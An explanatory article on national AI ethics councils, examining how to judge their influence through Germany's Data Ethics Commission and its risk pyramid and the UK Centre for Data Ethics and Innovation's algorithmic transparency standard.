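# National AI ethics councils and advisory bodies

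## What national AI ethics bodies are and how to judge their influence

National AI ethics bodies are the commissions, councils, committees and offices that governments set up to advise them on how to use and regulate artificial intelligence responsibly. Their members are mostly academics, lawyers, company staff, civil servants and people from campaign groups. They write reports, comment on drafts and answer ministers' questions. Few can compel anyone to act, and the government decides what to do with their advice. Four are good test cases for whether the advice changes anything: Germany's Data Ethics Commission, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the US National AI Advisory Committee and the algorithm oversight unit of the Dutch data protection authority.

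The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, puts all such bodies in one category in the public database of AI policies on its OECD.AI Policy Observatory website. The OECD's *Regulatory oversight and ethical advice bodies* covers dedicated authorities and publicly funded boards that "assess, monitor and/or advise" on formal regulation, soft law (guidance and codes that no court enforces) or ethical frameworks. They may advise on how to implement such rules or on whether a country needs them. The OECD's two examples are data protection authorities, which can investigate and fine companies, and bioethics committees, which can publish opinions but not enforce them.

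The OECD's staff had earlier drawn a finer map. Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata (2021), in *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles*, described four ways in which governments organise AI policy:

- They give the national AI strategy to an existing ministry, as Estonia did with its Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications.
- They create a new coordinating office, such as Singapore's National AI Office.
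- They appoint a group of AI experts to report on opportunities and risks, such as Canada's Advisory Council on AI.
- They take input from oversight and advisory bodies for AI and data ethics.

The OECD lists ethics bodies under the last of these headings, naming Germany's Data Ethics Commission, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, and New Zealand's Data Ethics Advisory Group. A country can fit under several headings at once. In 2021 the UK had an Office for AI, an AI Council of outside experts and the Centre. Expert groups and ethics bodies are also hard to tell apart, since both produce advice that ministers may ignore. The German commission had delivered its report in October 2019 and dissolved, well before the OECD listed it in June 2021, so a place on the list shows that a government once created a body but does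 not show that the body still exists.

### Three forms

For judging influence, the legal and financial position of a body matters more than its title. A temporary commission has a fixed task and an end date, and it dissolves after it reports. A standing body has no fixed end date, and ministers expect advice from it continuously. Both are advisory bodies, meaning groups appointed by government to give advice that nobody has to follow. An AI oversight unit is a team inside an existing regulator that monitors AI and advises on its supervision or coordinates it. The usual arrangements look like this, though individual countries depart from them:

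| | Temporary commission | Standing body | AI oversight unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Ministers, for one task | A minister, department or senior official, for renewable terms | The regulator hires staff |
| Who pays | The sponsoring ministry, until the report is out | The sponsoring department, year by year | The regulator, from its own budget or from money the government adds for the purpose |
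| Must the government reply? | No, unless it promised to | Only if a statute or the terms of reference require it | No, where the unit gives policy advice |
| Powers | None beyond publishing | Usually none | Those the regulator already has, such as investigation and fines |

Each arrangement has a weakness. Members of a temporary commission can be blunt because they have no budget to protect, but once the commission disbands, nobody is responsible for following up on its recommendations. Members of a standing body can keep following up, but they depend for funding on the people they question. Staff of an oversight unit are protected by the regulator's independence, but they can act only within the laws the regulator enforces.

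Bodies also differ in whether they have a statutory footing, meaning that an act of parliament or congress establishes them and sets their tasks. A minister alone cannot abolish a body that has one. Most data protection authorities have a statutory footing, while many advisory councils exist because a minister announced them. Statutory footing does little for a body's influence, since a minister can still ignore its reports.

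Such bodies are now common. Ireland has an AI Advisory Council and Slovakia has a Standing Commission on Ethics and Regulation of AI, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In March 2025 the government of the Australian Capital Territory set up an AI Advisory Group for its own departments, which the OECD lists among recent initiatives. New Zealand followed in June 2025 with an AI Expert Advisory Panel for the public service. According to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Government Chief Digital Officer appoints AI Expert Advisory Panel* (2025), the Government Chief Digital Officer picks the members for terms of up to two years. The department calls the panel's expertise independent. That may well be true of its members, who include a professor as chair and a bank executive, but the officer they advise also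 sets the panel's direction.

### How advice takes effect

Advisers without powers can still change what a government does, and they can do it in several ways.

National AI ethics bodies can supply concepts for legislation. Drafters of an AI law need definitions, categories and reasons for treating some systems more strictly than others. A commission that has already worked these out and written down its arguments saves the drafters months. The best-known such concept is risk-based regulation, in which rules get stricter as the harm a system could do increases.

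Advisory bodies can influence policy very directly by writing the text themselves. China's government created a National Specialised Advisory Committee for AI Governance in March 2019, and by June the committee had published eight governance principles, as Galindo-Romero and colleagues recount. In Greece, a High-Level Advisory Committee under the prime minister developed the Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation, which the government adopted in 2024 while its formal AI strategy was still in preparation.

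Advisory bodies can question a project early. New Zealand's digital officer may ask the new panel for technical analysis or peer review of an agency's work. If a reviewer asks during the design phase who will correct the system's mistakes, and nobody can answer, the agency may redesign the project or quietly drop it. Raising such questions is probably among the more useful things an adviser can do, though it leaves almost no public record.

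National AI ethics bodies can also lend support to a choice that officials have already made. A minister who wants a new rule but faces a reluctant finance ministry can cite an expert report recommending it. The rule might fail without the report, even if the report changes nobody's mind about the merits. Ministers can also appoint a commission to delay a rule they don't want.

### Uptake, attribution and duration

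Because advice works in such different ways, a single question about "impact" gets muddled answers. Three narrower tests are more useful.

Uptake is the adoption of a recommendation in a law, rule, budget or official practice. Comparing the recommendation with what the government later did shows whether uptake occurred. Partial adoption is common and needs careful judgement. For example, a ministry that answers a call for compulsory audits with a voluntary audit guide has addressed auditing but left out the requirement.

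Attribution is evidence that the body's advice, and not something else, led to the uptake. Duration is whether the result outlasted a change of minister or government, with the rule still in force, the budget line still funded and the office still open.

A government's adoption of a recommendation is, by itself, little evidence that the advisory body had influence. Suppose a commission recommends in March that hospitals register every AI system they use to rank patients by urgency, and in October the health ministry issues a rule with the same wording. A scorecard of recommendations would count this as a success. But suppose also that the ministry had circulated a draft of the rule the previous autumn, that the official who wrote the draft then served as the commission's secretary, and that an international agreement required the country to have such a register by the end of the year anyway.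 In that case, the commission made no difference to whether hospitals have to register.

Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the UK parliament who belonged to the OECD's expert network, observed that in 2020 the Council of Europe, the OECD and the EU were all turning ethical principles into practice, mostly through risk-based approaches. A national commission that recommended risk-based regulation around that time, and later saw it become law, was therefore one of many bodies favouring that approach. The law would probably have matched the commission's recommendation even if the commission had never existed.

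Evidence that a body's advice shaped a law varies in strength. An official statement thanking the body for its work is weak evidence, because it may only be polite. Distinctive wording or an unusual scheme that appears first in the body's report and then in the law is much stronger evidence, as is a dated draft that changed after the advice arrived, or testimony from the drafters that they worked from the report. The most persuasive case would be one in which the government had publicly planned something else and changed its plan because of the advice.

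The tests can also miss influence. Advice that stops a project leaves no uptake to count, and advice that only strengthens a minister's position may not change the text of a rule. A poor score on all three tests is therefore weaker evidence against a body that mainly conducts private reviews than against one that mainly publishes recommendations.

### Few governments have checked

Governments seem to have run few such tests on their own AI policies. For *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (2022), Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University searched the OECD's site for evaluations of every kind of AI policy. The site had 814 entries from 61 countries and the EU, of which 30 were blank and four were duplicates, leaving 780. Governments had marked 48 of these as evaluated. Aaronson and a research assistant followed the links and found four assessments that used a clear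 method to measure whether a programme had met its objectives.

In the *Executive Summary* of the final version, Aaronson reports that 27 of the 48 had no link to any evaluation. Eight linked to reports that described a programme without assessing it, three to error pages, and two to government websites where the evaluation was missing. Three more had no stated method, so Aaronson classed them as in progress, and one was a Japanese document that the researchers could not translate. Aaronson judged the remaining four useful and credible, though not completely independent.

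The 2022 paper classifies 31 of the entries as advisory bodies, and governments had not described any of them as evaluated. Only one of the four real evaluations, a 2011 review of Norway's data protection authority, covered the kind of institution in the OECD's category. The evaluators examined whether the authority had the staff and expertise for its tasks, and found that it was overwhelmed at times and behind on its responsibilities. Their findings concern capacity and predate most of today's AI policy, so they provide little evidence about influence.

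When Aaronson showed the OECD an early version, it replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and that it might be too soon to evaluate them. It added that it encourages countries to evaluate their initiatives and to think about what data they will need. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had begun decades earlier. Both points are fair, but the OECD's is stronger for advisory bodies, since many of them were two or three years old. It does not apply to temporary commissions such as Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which was on the site in 2022, nearly three years after it had finished its work.

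The count also has limits. National officials choose what to enter, so the count would miss any evaluation that nobody linked. Aaronson also concedes that the sorting into types may be arbitrary, because many initiatives fit more than one. Because of these weaknesses, the count could have missed a handful of evaluations, but hardly hundreds.

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for advisory bodies. The nearest later figures concern national AI strategies. The OECD (2024) told ministers that monitoring and evaluation mechanisms were "still rare", when its database held 1,020 initiatives. In the survey behind its 2025 report on the EU, more than half of the 27 member states said they had evaluated their AI strategies, but few had published the results. Some of those evaluations only tracked progress. Austria follows 65 measures and counts 55 as complete, which measures uptake. In France,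 an outside body, the Court of Auditors, examined the research part of the national strategy in 2023. The OECD had predicted that evaluation would spread as policies matured. This has partly happened for strategies, but advisory bodies remain largely unexamined.

### The charge of ethics washing

A harsher explanation for the missing evidence is that influence was never the purpose. Ethics washing is the charge that people use talk of ethics to look responsible while they avoid binding rules. The title of Wagner (2018), *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, makes this accusation. DataEthics repeats one of Wagner's examples in *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*. On a conference panel in 2018, a member of the ethics team at the AI company Google DeepMind stressed how ethically the firm behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's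 health data without a legal basis.

Wagner's example is about a company, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger brought the charge closer to public institutions in 2019. Metzinger, a member of the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI ethics, accused industry of cultivating ethical debate to buy time and delay effective regulation. The accusation changes slightly when applied to national bodies, because a government that convenes an ethics board may hope to avoid the work and disputes of regulating, whereas a company hopes to avoid being regulated.

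Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts much of this, arguing that the word "ethics" has become a weapon in support of deregulation, self-regulation and hands-off governance. But Bietti also objects to the backlash, which reduces ethics to ethics boards and company codes and so trivialises moral philosophy along with them. Bietti is defending moral argument, however, and a defence of advisory bodies needs more concrete evidence, namely cases in which non-binding advice prepared the way for binding law.

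The OECD's AI principles offer at least one clear example of influence at the international level. They are not binding, but the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, as the OECD reported to its ministers. The OECD has an interest in saying so, but anyone can compare the texts, and shared wording is fairly good evidence that the definition came from the OECD. The example is modest, because a definition settles which systems a law covers but forbids nothing by itself, so a firm that wanted weak rules could accept it. A duty or prohibition that began as ethical advice and became law over the objections of the companies it restricts would be much stronger evidence against Wagner and Metzinger's criticism. A government that accepts a commission's proposals for training courses and research grants but shelves its proposal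 for licences can report high uptake and still deserve that criticism.

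## Germany's Data Ethics Commission, 2018 to 2019

Germany's federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission, a temporary body of 16 people, on 18 July 2018 and gave it a year to recommend ethical guidelines and rules for data, algorithms and AI. The three governing parties had promised such a body in their coalition agreement that spring. They hoped that answering the ethical questions would speed up digital projects and settle conflicts over data policy.

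### Members and working method

The interior and justice ministries led the choice of members and drew up the questions the commission would answer. Most of the 16 members served in a personal capacity, but three seats belonged to institutions: the consumer federation vzbv, the industry federation BDI and the federal data protection commissioner. Klaus Müller, the head of vzbv, and Dieter Kempf, the president of BDI, sat on the commission. Ulrich Kelber joined in January 2019 when he became federal data protection commissioner, as he said in *Alle meine Daten* (2019), a speech about the commission's results. Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein and also a member, described the commission's work in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation.

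Few members had thorough training in ethics, and lawyers were the largest group. Hansen thought this suited the task, since the government had asked for options for regulation as well as ethical guidelines.

The members met every month for at least two days, unpaid and alongside their ordinary jobs. They agreed quickly on general principles but disagreed on the details, so they worked through concrete scenarios. They adopted all the recommendations by consensus. vzbv later called the result a broad social consensus. That overstates what agreement among 16 people chosen by the government can show, although the heads of the main industry and consumer federations had both accepted the same text.

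### The opinion

The commission delivered its 240-page opinion, with 75 recommendations, on 23 October 2019, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*. About half of the recommendations concern data. For instance, the members rejected ownership rights in data and wanted criminal penalties for re-identifying people in anonymised data.

The other half concern "algorithmic systems". The Data Ethics Commission chose this wider term because it regarded AI as one variant among many and thought it raised much the same ethical and legal questions as other software that makes or shapes decisions. It opposed making such systems legal persons that would pay for the damage they cause. It argued that a bank using an autonomous system to check customers' creditworthiness should be at least as liable as if an employee had done the checking.

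The members also called for binding law in the dispute behind the ethics-washing charge, writing that regulation "is necessary, and cannot be replaced by ethical principles".

### The criticality pyramid

The commission's best-known idea is a five-level scale, which it drew as a pyramid. A system's level depends on its "criticality", meaning its potential for harm. The commission wanted assessors to consider both how likely and how severe the harm would be.

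Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how many people the system affects and how it affects society. Likelihood depends partly on how much the software contributes to the decision and whether anyone can reverse the effects. A public authority or a dominant company can also do more damage than a small firm. Assessors should therefore examine the software together with its training data, staff and setting. The same scoring program could be assigned a low risk level in a small shop and a higher one at a platform that sellers cannot avoid.

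The duties build up from level to level:

| Level | Potential for harm | Rules the commission proposed | Nearest category in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing beyond ordinary product quality rules | Minimal risk, with no special duties |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to regulators, checks after launch | Disclosure duties for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other uses |
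| 3 | Regular or significant | The above, plus possible licensing before use | High risk |
| 4 | Serious | The above, plus stricter oversight, which could include publishing the factors, weights, data and model, and giving regulators a live connection | High risk |
| 5 | Untenable | A partial or complete ban | Prohibited practices |

The opinion's example for level 1 is the algorithm in a drinks machine. Its example for level 2 is an online shop that adjusts its prices to supply and demand but does not personalise them, because even those prices may hide discrimination. Both examples appear in *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), a reply from Bitkom, the digital industry's association. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020) gives certain autonomous weapons as an example for level 5. Hansen placed an email spam filter among the less critical systems and anything that could injure or kill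 people much higher.

Two rules would apply at every level. Operators would have to label even a harmless system if people might mistake it for a human in an ethically relevant way. Public authorities would have to treat their own systems as particularly sensitive and carry out at least a comprehensive risk assessment.

### How the EU AI Act compares

The EU AI Act of 2024 also sorts systems by risk. Like the commission's scheme, it bans systems at the highest risk level and leaves those at the lowest level alone. The two schemes differ more at the levels in between.

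The commission wanted legislators to set criteria that assessors could apply to any system. The EU AI Act relies mostly on lists instead. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Firms can check a list more easily than they can apply criteria, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply to a harmful system that the lists don't cover.

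Level 3 of the pyramid could involve a licence, whereas under the Act most developers of systems for listed purposes assess their own compliance and need no official approval beforehand. The Act also does not give regulators the permanent live connection that the commission considered for level 4. The commission wanted every operator at level 2 to publish a risk assessment, but the Act requires disclosure only in particular situations.

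The pyramid and the Act also differ in scope. A simple formula that decides who receives a benefit could reach a high level of the pyramid, but the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also exempts military systems, including the weapons that vzbv gave as the example for level 5. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. These models have no obvious place in the pyramid because it grades applications and they have no single application.

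### From Berlin to Brussels

The commission had asked for this kind of law in Recommendation 43, which called for an EU regulation with general rules for algorithmic systems. More specific laws would then add detail for each sector.

Four months later, in February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document on its plans. The White Paper describes the German commission's five levels, from no regulation for the most harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. It cites them alongside national schemes from Denmark and Malta, and warns that separate national rules could fragment the EU's market. For its own plan, the European Commission proposed a cruder division into high-risk applications and everything else.

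The German government's reply to the White Paper asked for a finer scale of risk, according to vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021). In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which had several risk classes and a list of bans. The plan changed after the advice arrived, which is some evidence that the advice influenced it. But the German government was one of many respondents, and the timing cannot show whose reply persuaded the drafters.

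The German commission's ideas could also have reached Brussels through two of its members before it published its opinion. Paul Nemitz was a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department. Christiane Woopen, one of the two co-spokespersons, chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Ideas could equally have travelled the other way, in which case the German commission was partly repeating what people in Brussels already thought.

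Others proposed risk tiers too. Bitkom pointed to Canada's assessment scheme for government algorithms and the EU's own ethics guidelines, which it considered more nuanced than the pyramid. It also sketched its own three-step scale, under which the law would permit plainly harmless uses, ban plainly critical ones, and allow those in between if firms took suitable precautions. Since Bitkom opposed the pyramid but still arrived at tiers with a ban at the top, the general idea cannot have depended on the commission.

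The EU clearly adopted the broad design the commission proposed, but the evidence that it did so because of the commission is much weaker. The commission probably helped keep bans and intermediate risk levels under discussion after the White Paper had settled on two categories, but the EU would very likely have passed a risk-based law without it.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans began to apply in February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the purposes listed in the Act, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In early 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both adopted negotiating positions that favoured a delay. European politicians have thus been most willing to postpone the duties closest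 to levels 3 and 4 of the Data Ethics Commission's scale.

### What Berlin and Brussels did with the recommendations

The German government's first account of the commission to parliament contained almost nothing about results. Members of the far-right AfD asked whether the commission had met monthly, held two public events and finished its report. On 6 November 2019, the federal government answered yes to all three questions. The deputies had not asked about carrying out the recommendations, and there was little to report two weeks after publication. But their questions came from the steps listed in the government's own digital strategy, which it could complete without adopting any of the recommendations.

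vzbv did the more demanding work. It chose ten topics from the opinion and set out for each what the commission wanted, who had to act and what they had done so far. Then it gave a rating on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". In April 2020 vzbv rated three topics as not implemented, five as hardly implemented and two as partly implemented. None scored higher.

The two "partly" ratings went to data portability, which lets people take their data to another provider, and to the documentation of sensitive systems. Risk-based regulation earned only "hardly", because the White Paper had just two categories and limited the strict one to certain sectors. The three failures were:

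- a duty to explain individual decisions to the people affected;
- a duty to publish risk assessments;
- a national centre of technical experts to help regulators inspect algorithms.

vzbv made these ratings six months after the opinion, when it had mostly plans to judge. By October 2021, after another round of ratings in 2020, it had a bill to assess. It still concluded that the European Commission and, on the whole, the German government were well behind the recommendations, but its findings on individual points were more mixed than before.

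vzbv welcomed the requirements for risk management, quality management and training data in the EU's AI bill. It also noted labelling duties for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes, and record-keeping duties that it thought would miss many critical systems. It mainly complained that the high-risk list was too short and overlooked financial harm, for example from "lie detectors" that insurers use on customers. The bill also gave people no explanation of decisions about them, did not make anyone publish an impact assessment, and often required no independent check of compliance. A separate EU bill would stop data intermediaries, which manage people's data on their behalf, from using that data for their own ends.

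The German government had pressed the European Commission to look for gaps in data protection law on scoring and profiling. It supported research on anonymisation and worked with the standards body DIN on a plan for AI standards. Parliament had passed a law providing for recognised services that manage people's consent to data use. But vzbv did not see the government pushing firmly to widen the AI Act or make risk assessments public. The expert centre did not exist, though the government could have created it without waiting for the EU. The government had founded an observatory for AI in work and society, but its stated tasks did not include helping regulators.

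Lawmakers closed some of these gaps before they passed the Act. The final text gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. It also adds life and health insurance pricing to the high-risk list and requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights. vzbv's 2021 verdict predates these changes, so it understates the eventual uptake of the commission's recommendations.

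vzbv was also judging the fate of advice that its own head had helped to write. As a consumer lobby it had reason to be strict, and it picked topics that matter to consumers, so its ratings do not describe all 75 recommendations. The evaluations measure uptake and make no attempt at attribution. They are nonetheless detailed and open about their reasons.

### Industry's objections

Bitkom agreed with the commission on several points, including the rejection of data ownership and the need for better-equipped data protection authorities. But it objected to the commission's pyramid of risk levels, which used a drinks machine to illustrate the harmless level, and asked whether everything more dangerous than that needed supervision. It also thought it excessive to regulate ordinary supply-and-demand pricing on the suspicion of hidden discrimination.

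The example was a poor choice because it makes the unregulated level look tiny, when the commission meant it to be large. But Bitkom exaggerated when it wrote that even washing machines and vending machines would need regulation, since Level 1 brings no special duties. Bitkom was also wrong to complain that the commission had ignored the likelihood of harm, at least judging by the opinion's official summary, which names both likelihood and severity.

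Bitkom's criticism of the boundaries between levels was stronger. The commission separated the levels with words such as "some", "significant" and "serious", and a company could not tell from these whether its product belonged on level 3 or level 4. The commission said legislators should work out the criteria, which is reasonable for an advisory body but left the hardest part undone. The Act's lists avoid much of this problem but leave the gaps that vzbv criticised.

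Bitkom also wanted regulators to compare an algorithm with whatever it replaces. A hiring program may discriminate less than the managers who used to choose, and a scale based only on the program's potential for harm would miss that improvement. The commission acknowledged that algorithms can bring benefits and urged the state to use the best technology available. But it did not build Bitkom's comparison into the levels, and the objection still seems a good one.

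Bitkom and the commission disagreed most deeply about general rules for algorithms. Bitkom wanted each sector to assess its own risks and feared that a law for all algorithms would duplicate data protection law. The commission had already argued that data protection law cannot cover every case, because algorithms can harm people's property, health or equal treatment even when they process no personal data. It also wanted sector regulators to do most of the supervising. EU lawmakers agreed with the commission that a general law was needed.

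### After the commission dissolved

The commission had already disbanded when Bitkom published its questions in April 2020, so it could not answer them. It also could not respond as a body to the White Paper, published two months earlier, or work out the criteria for its own levels while the AI Act was being drafted. Individual members could still speak, but only for themselves or their employers. The vzbv did the follow-up, covering ten topics from a consumer's point of view.

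A standing body might have pressed the government harder on the expert centre, the recommendation most clearly within its power to carry out, but the commission could not have been that body. Writing in FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen doubted that the unpaid members could have kept up that pace for long and suspected that many were relieved when it ended. Hansen also wrote that the commission saw its opinion as an invitation to further debate and that the proposals now needed to become more concrete, but the government had not given anyone the job of making them so.

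## The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018 to 2025

The UK government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 as a standing body, so unlike Germany's commission, it could keep working on its recommendations after publishing them. In 2020 it recommended that public bodies be required to disclose the algorithms they use, and its staff then worked on the scheme that departments now use to publish these disclosures. Departments met a government target for publishing them at the end of 2025. By then, ministers had closed the centre's board, dropped its name and divided its work among other teams.

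### An interim body

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published its plan for the centre in June 2018. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* set out three tasks: to look for gaps in regulation, agree good practice with regulators and industry, and advise ministers on what to change. The centre would not be a regulator, because the department thought the UK already had a strong network of them. Ministers promised to seek statutory footing for the centre "as soon as possible" and called this critical to its independence and authority.

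More than 100 organisations and individuals replied to the consultation on the centre. Some businesses feared that it would concentrate on ethics at the expense of innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice. Many supported making the centre a statutory body, though most thought this should follow a trial phase. A few suggested giving it powers such as a right to request information.

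In its response to the consultation, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), DCMS agreed to the trial phase and said the government would run the centre on an "interim footing" and test its usefulness before creating a statutory body. Until then the chair would answer to the Secretary of State, who also had to agree the centre's work programme each year, so the minister it advised could influence which questions it asked. No government brought forward the legislation for a permanent arrangement, so Parliament never considered one.

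The centre's staff were officials who did the research, wrote the reports and developed practical tools. Its board consisted of outside experts who advised on the centre's direction and projects. Ministers appointed the board through the standard public appointments process, and Roger Taylor was its first chair.

By April 2022 the board had eight members (CDEI, *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2022). Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was interim chair. The others included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Marion Oswald, a legal academic who chaired a police data ethics committee; and James Plunkett of the advice charity Citizens Advice.

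### The bias review

In its 2018 autumn budget the government asked the centre to study bias in decisions that organisations make with algorithms. The centre's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, published in November 2020, covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The centre chose these sectors because their organisations made important decisions about individuals, were using more algorithms and had a history of bias.

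One of its main recommendations was that the government should impose "a mandatory transparency obligation" on all public sector organisations that use algorithms with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. This would presumably cover software that helps a council decide which families a social worker should visit.

Global Government Forum's *UK review urges mandatory transparency on use of algorithms in public sector* (2020) reported that, under the review's proposal, public bodies would have to publish how they had decided to use an algorithm, what type it was, how they used it and what they had done to ensure fair treatment.

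The centre gave several reasons in a set of slides, CDEI (2021). Public bodies already publish information about decisions that people make without algorithms, such as caseworkers' manuals. If software takes over part of a caseworker's job and nobody publishes an equivalent, the public knows less than before. The centre also thought that individual teams would find it hard to be open on their own, that publication would improve the quality of their work, and that the government could use its buying power to influence the wider market.

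### What a record contains

In November 2021 the government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It consists of a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a public collection of completed templates, called records, on the government's website.

Each record has two tiers. The first briefly explains in plain language what the tool is, how the organisation uses it and why. The second gives experts more detail about how the tool works and which data its developers used to train it, according to National Technology News' *Gov national standard to tackle algorithmic bias*. Records also cover how the organisation manages risks and what part trained staff play in decisions, as Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* explains.

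The Foreign Office, for example, uses AI to get information more quickly to British people who need help abroad. *Government putting AI to work across its departments* (Horton, 2024) describes this tool while covering a batch of records that the government published in December 2024. Someone who had received poor advice from the Foreign Office could learn from such a record that software may have been involved. But the organisation that uses a tool also fills in the record, so the record is not independent evidence that the tool works or treats people fairly.

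### From pilot to requirement

The government first piloted the standard in several organisations, and take-up was slow. In 2023 a former board member told The Record that central government had not adopted it widely, and was disappointed that ministers had not promoted it in their March 2023 white paper on AI regulation (*British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*). Oswald wrote in CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), a collection of farewell messages from the board, that the standard "deserves to be more widely known and adopted".

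Accounts differ on when the standard became mandatory. *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), a minister's written answer to parliament, gives February 2024, while *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives 2025. The government probably announced the requirement in February 2024 and applied it in stages, since Murray (2026) describes a "phased mandatory rollout" in *Government Departments*.

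It applies to all government departments. It also applies to arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, if they deliver public or frontline services or deal directly with the public.

The government's target was to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover arm's-length bodies. The government met it, and by April 2026 the collection held 125 records, with more to come.

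The 125 records could cover nearly all the tools subject to the rules or leave many out, because the number of tools in use is unknown. In January 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools central government was running, and Murray replied in February that departments had no single compulsory way of reporting them for a central count. A department could also meet the target without publishing anything about a tool it had failed to identify.

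### How much of the recommendation survived

The government adopted a large part of the recommendation, though it narrowed the list of organisations:

| | The centre's proposal, 2020 | The requirement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | All public sector organisations | Departments, and arm's-length bodies that serve or deal directly with the public |
| Which tools | Those with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals | Those that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public |
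| What they publish | The decision to use the tool, its type, its use and steps to ensure fairness | Purpose, workings, data, risks and the role of staff |
| Legal force | "Mandatory", with the legal form left open | Government policy, with no law behind it |

Unlike the proposal, the requirement covers chatbots that answer questions from the public, even if they make no decisions.

The narrower list of organisations is a serious loss, however, because it leaves out the public bodies that the centre had examined most closely. The centre had studied policing and local government, but the requirement does not apply to police forces or councils, though they can publish records voluntarily. The review's other two sectors, recruitment and finance, consist mostly of private firms, which the recommendation did not cover.

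Enforcement relies on control over funding. Murray told parliament that a team must commit to publishing a record before it asks for funds for a relevant tool. This gives officials a practical way to hold back a careless project, which many voluntary codes lack. The requirement probably works less well for tools that departments already own or can build without more money. It also secures only a promise, so someone still has to check that the team publishes the record.

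The evidence for the centre's influence is better than in the German case. When the UK government launched the standard, it cited the centre's review and the recommendation for a mandatory obligation. The standard came a year after the review and covers much the same information. The centre also took part in the work. CDEI's *Overview of our review into bias in algorithmic decision making* (2020) already discusses a pilot in response to the recommendation, and the centre later thanked its board for supporting the standard's rollout.

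But the government also presented the standard as a commitment from its National AI Strategy and its National Data Strategy, and it had published the data strategy two months before the review. Ministers had another reason to act after the summer of 2020, when an algorithm estimated grades for pupils whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The scandal over the unfair advantage it gave private schools made secretive algorithms a political problem.

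The government might well have promised more openness without the centre, but it would have been less likely to produce a common template and a public collection of records so early. Many governments face similar pressures, yet only 11 of 36 OECD countries have a formal transparency standard and six have an open register of algorithms, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*. The centre gave the UK government a specific proposal and people who could carry it out.

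The centre's influence on the decision to make the standard mandatory is much less certain. Ministers passed over the standard in their white paper of March 2023, closed the centre's board that September and made publication compulsory in February 2024. The centre's staff were still working inside the ministry and may have persuaded ministers, but the known sequence of events is not enough to show that they did.

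The standard has so far survived the break-up of the centre and the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. Estonia's government has translated and piloted it. The UK government has reviewed it with CEIMIA, an AI institute in Montreal, and is considering recommendations for an update. No law backs the requirement, though, so a minister could withdraw it without a vote in parliament.

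### The end of the board

The government closed the centre's board on 9 September 2023 without a public announcement. Officials changed the board's web page without alerting subscribers, and The Record broke the story later that month. Members had learned of the decision in August. Lawrence, the interim chair, said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

A former senior official at the centre blamed ministers' loss of interest, telling The Record that they "weren't invested in what we were doing". By 2023 the centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. The government's Office for AI also struggled to get attention, and its white papers were repeatedly delayed.

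The centre's lack of statutory footing left it exposed to these changes. The same official said that staff had assumed it would leave government and gain that footing, or at least become an arm's-length body. Instead, ministers brought it entirely inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. Statutory footing could not have made ministers interested in the board's advice, but it would have stopped them from abolishing the board on their own.

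Political attention had also moved to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was preparing an international summit on AI safety and had given a new Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million. The centre mostly worked on systems already in use, such as tools that help officials make decisions.

A former board member suggested in Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* that it was politically easier for ministers to focus on future "existential" risks than to examine how departments were then using AI. This is a guess about motives, and the taskforce's existence does not confirm it, because the government could study dangerous future models and still take advice on welfare or policing software.

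DSIT gave a more routine explanation, saying that members had served fixed terms and that it now wanted to draw on a wider range of experts, including former board members, without a formal board. The terms were indeed fixed, and several members had joined in 2021, but this does not explain why the government appointed no successors. The former member told Computer Weekly that the board could have continued.

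That same month, just before the centre's board closed, the government had announced appointments to an advisory board for the Frontier AI Taskforce. This also fits poorly with a preference for informal advice, since the government evidently still saw a use for formal boards on subjects it cared about.

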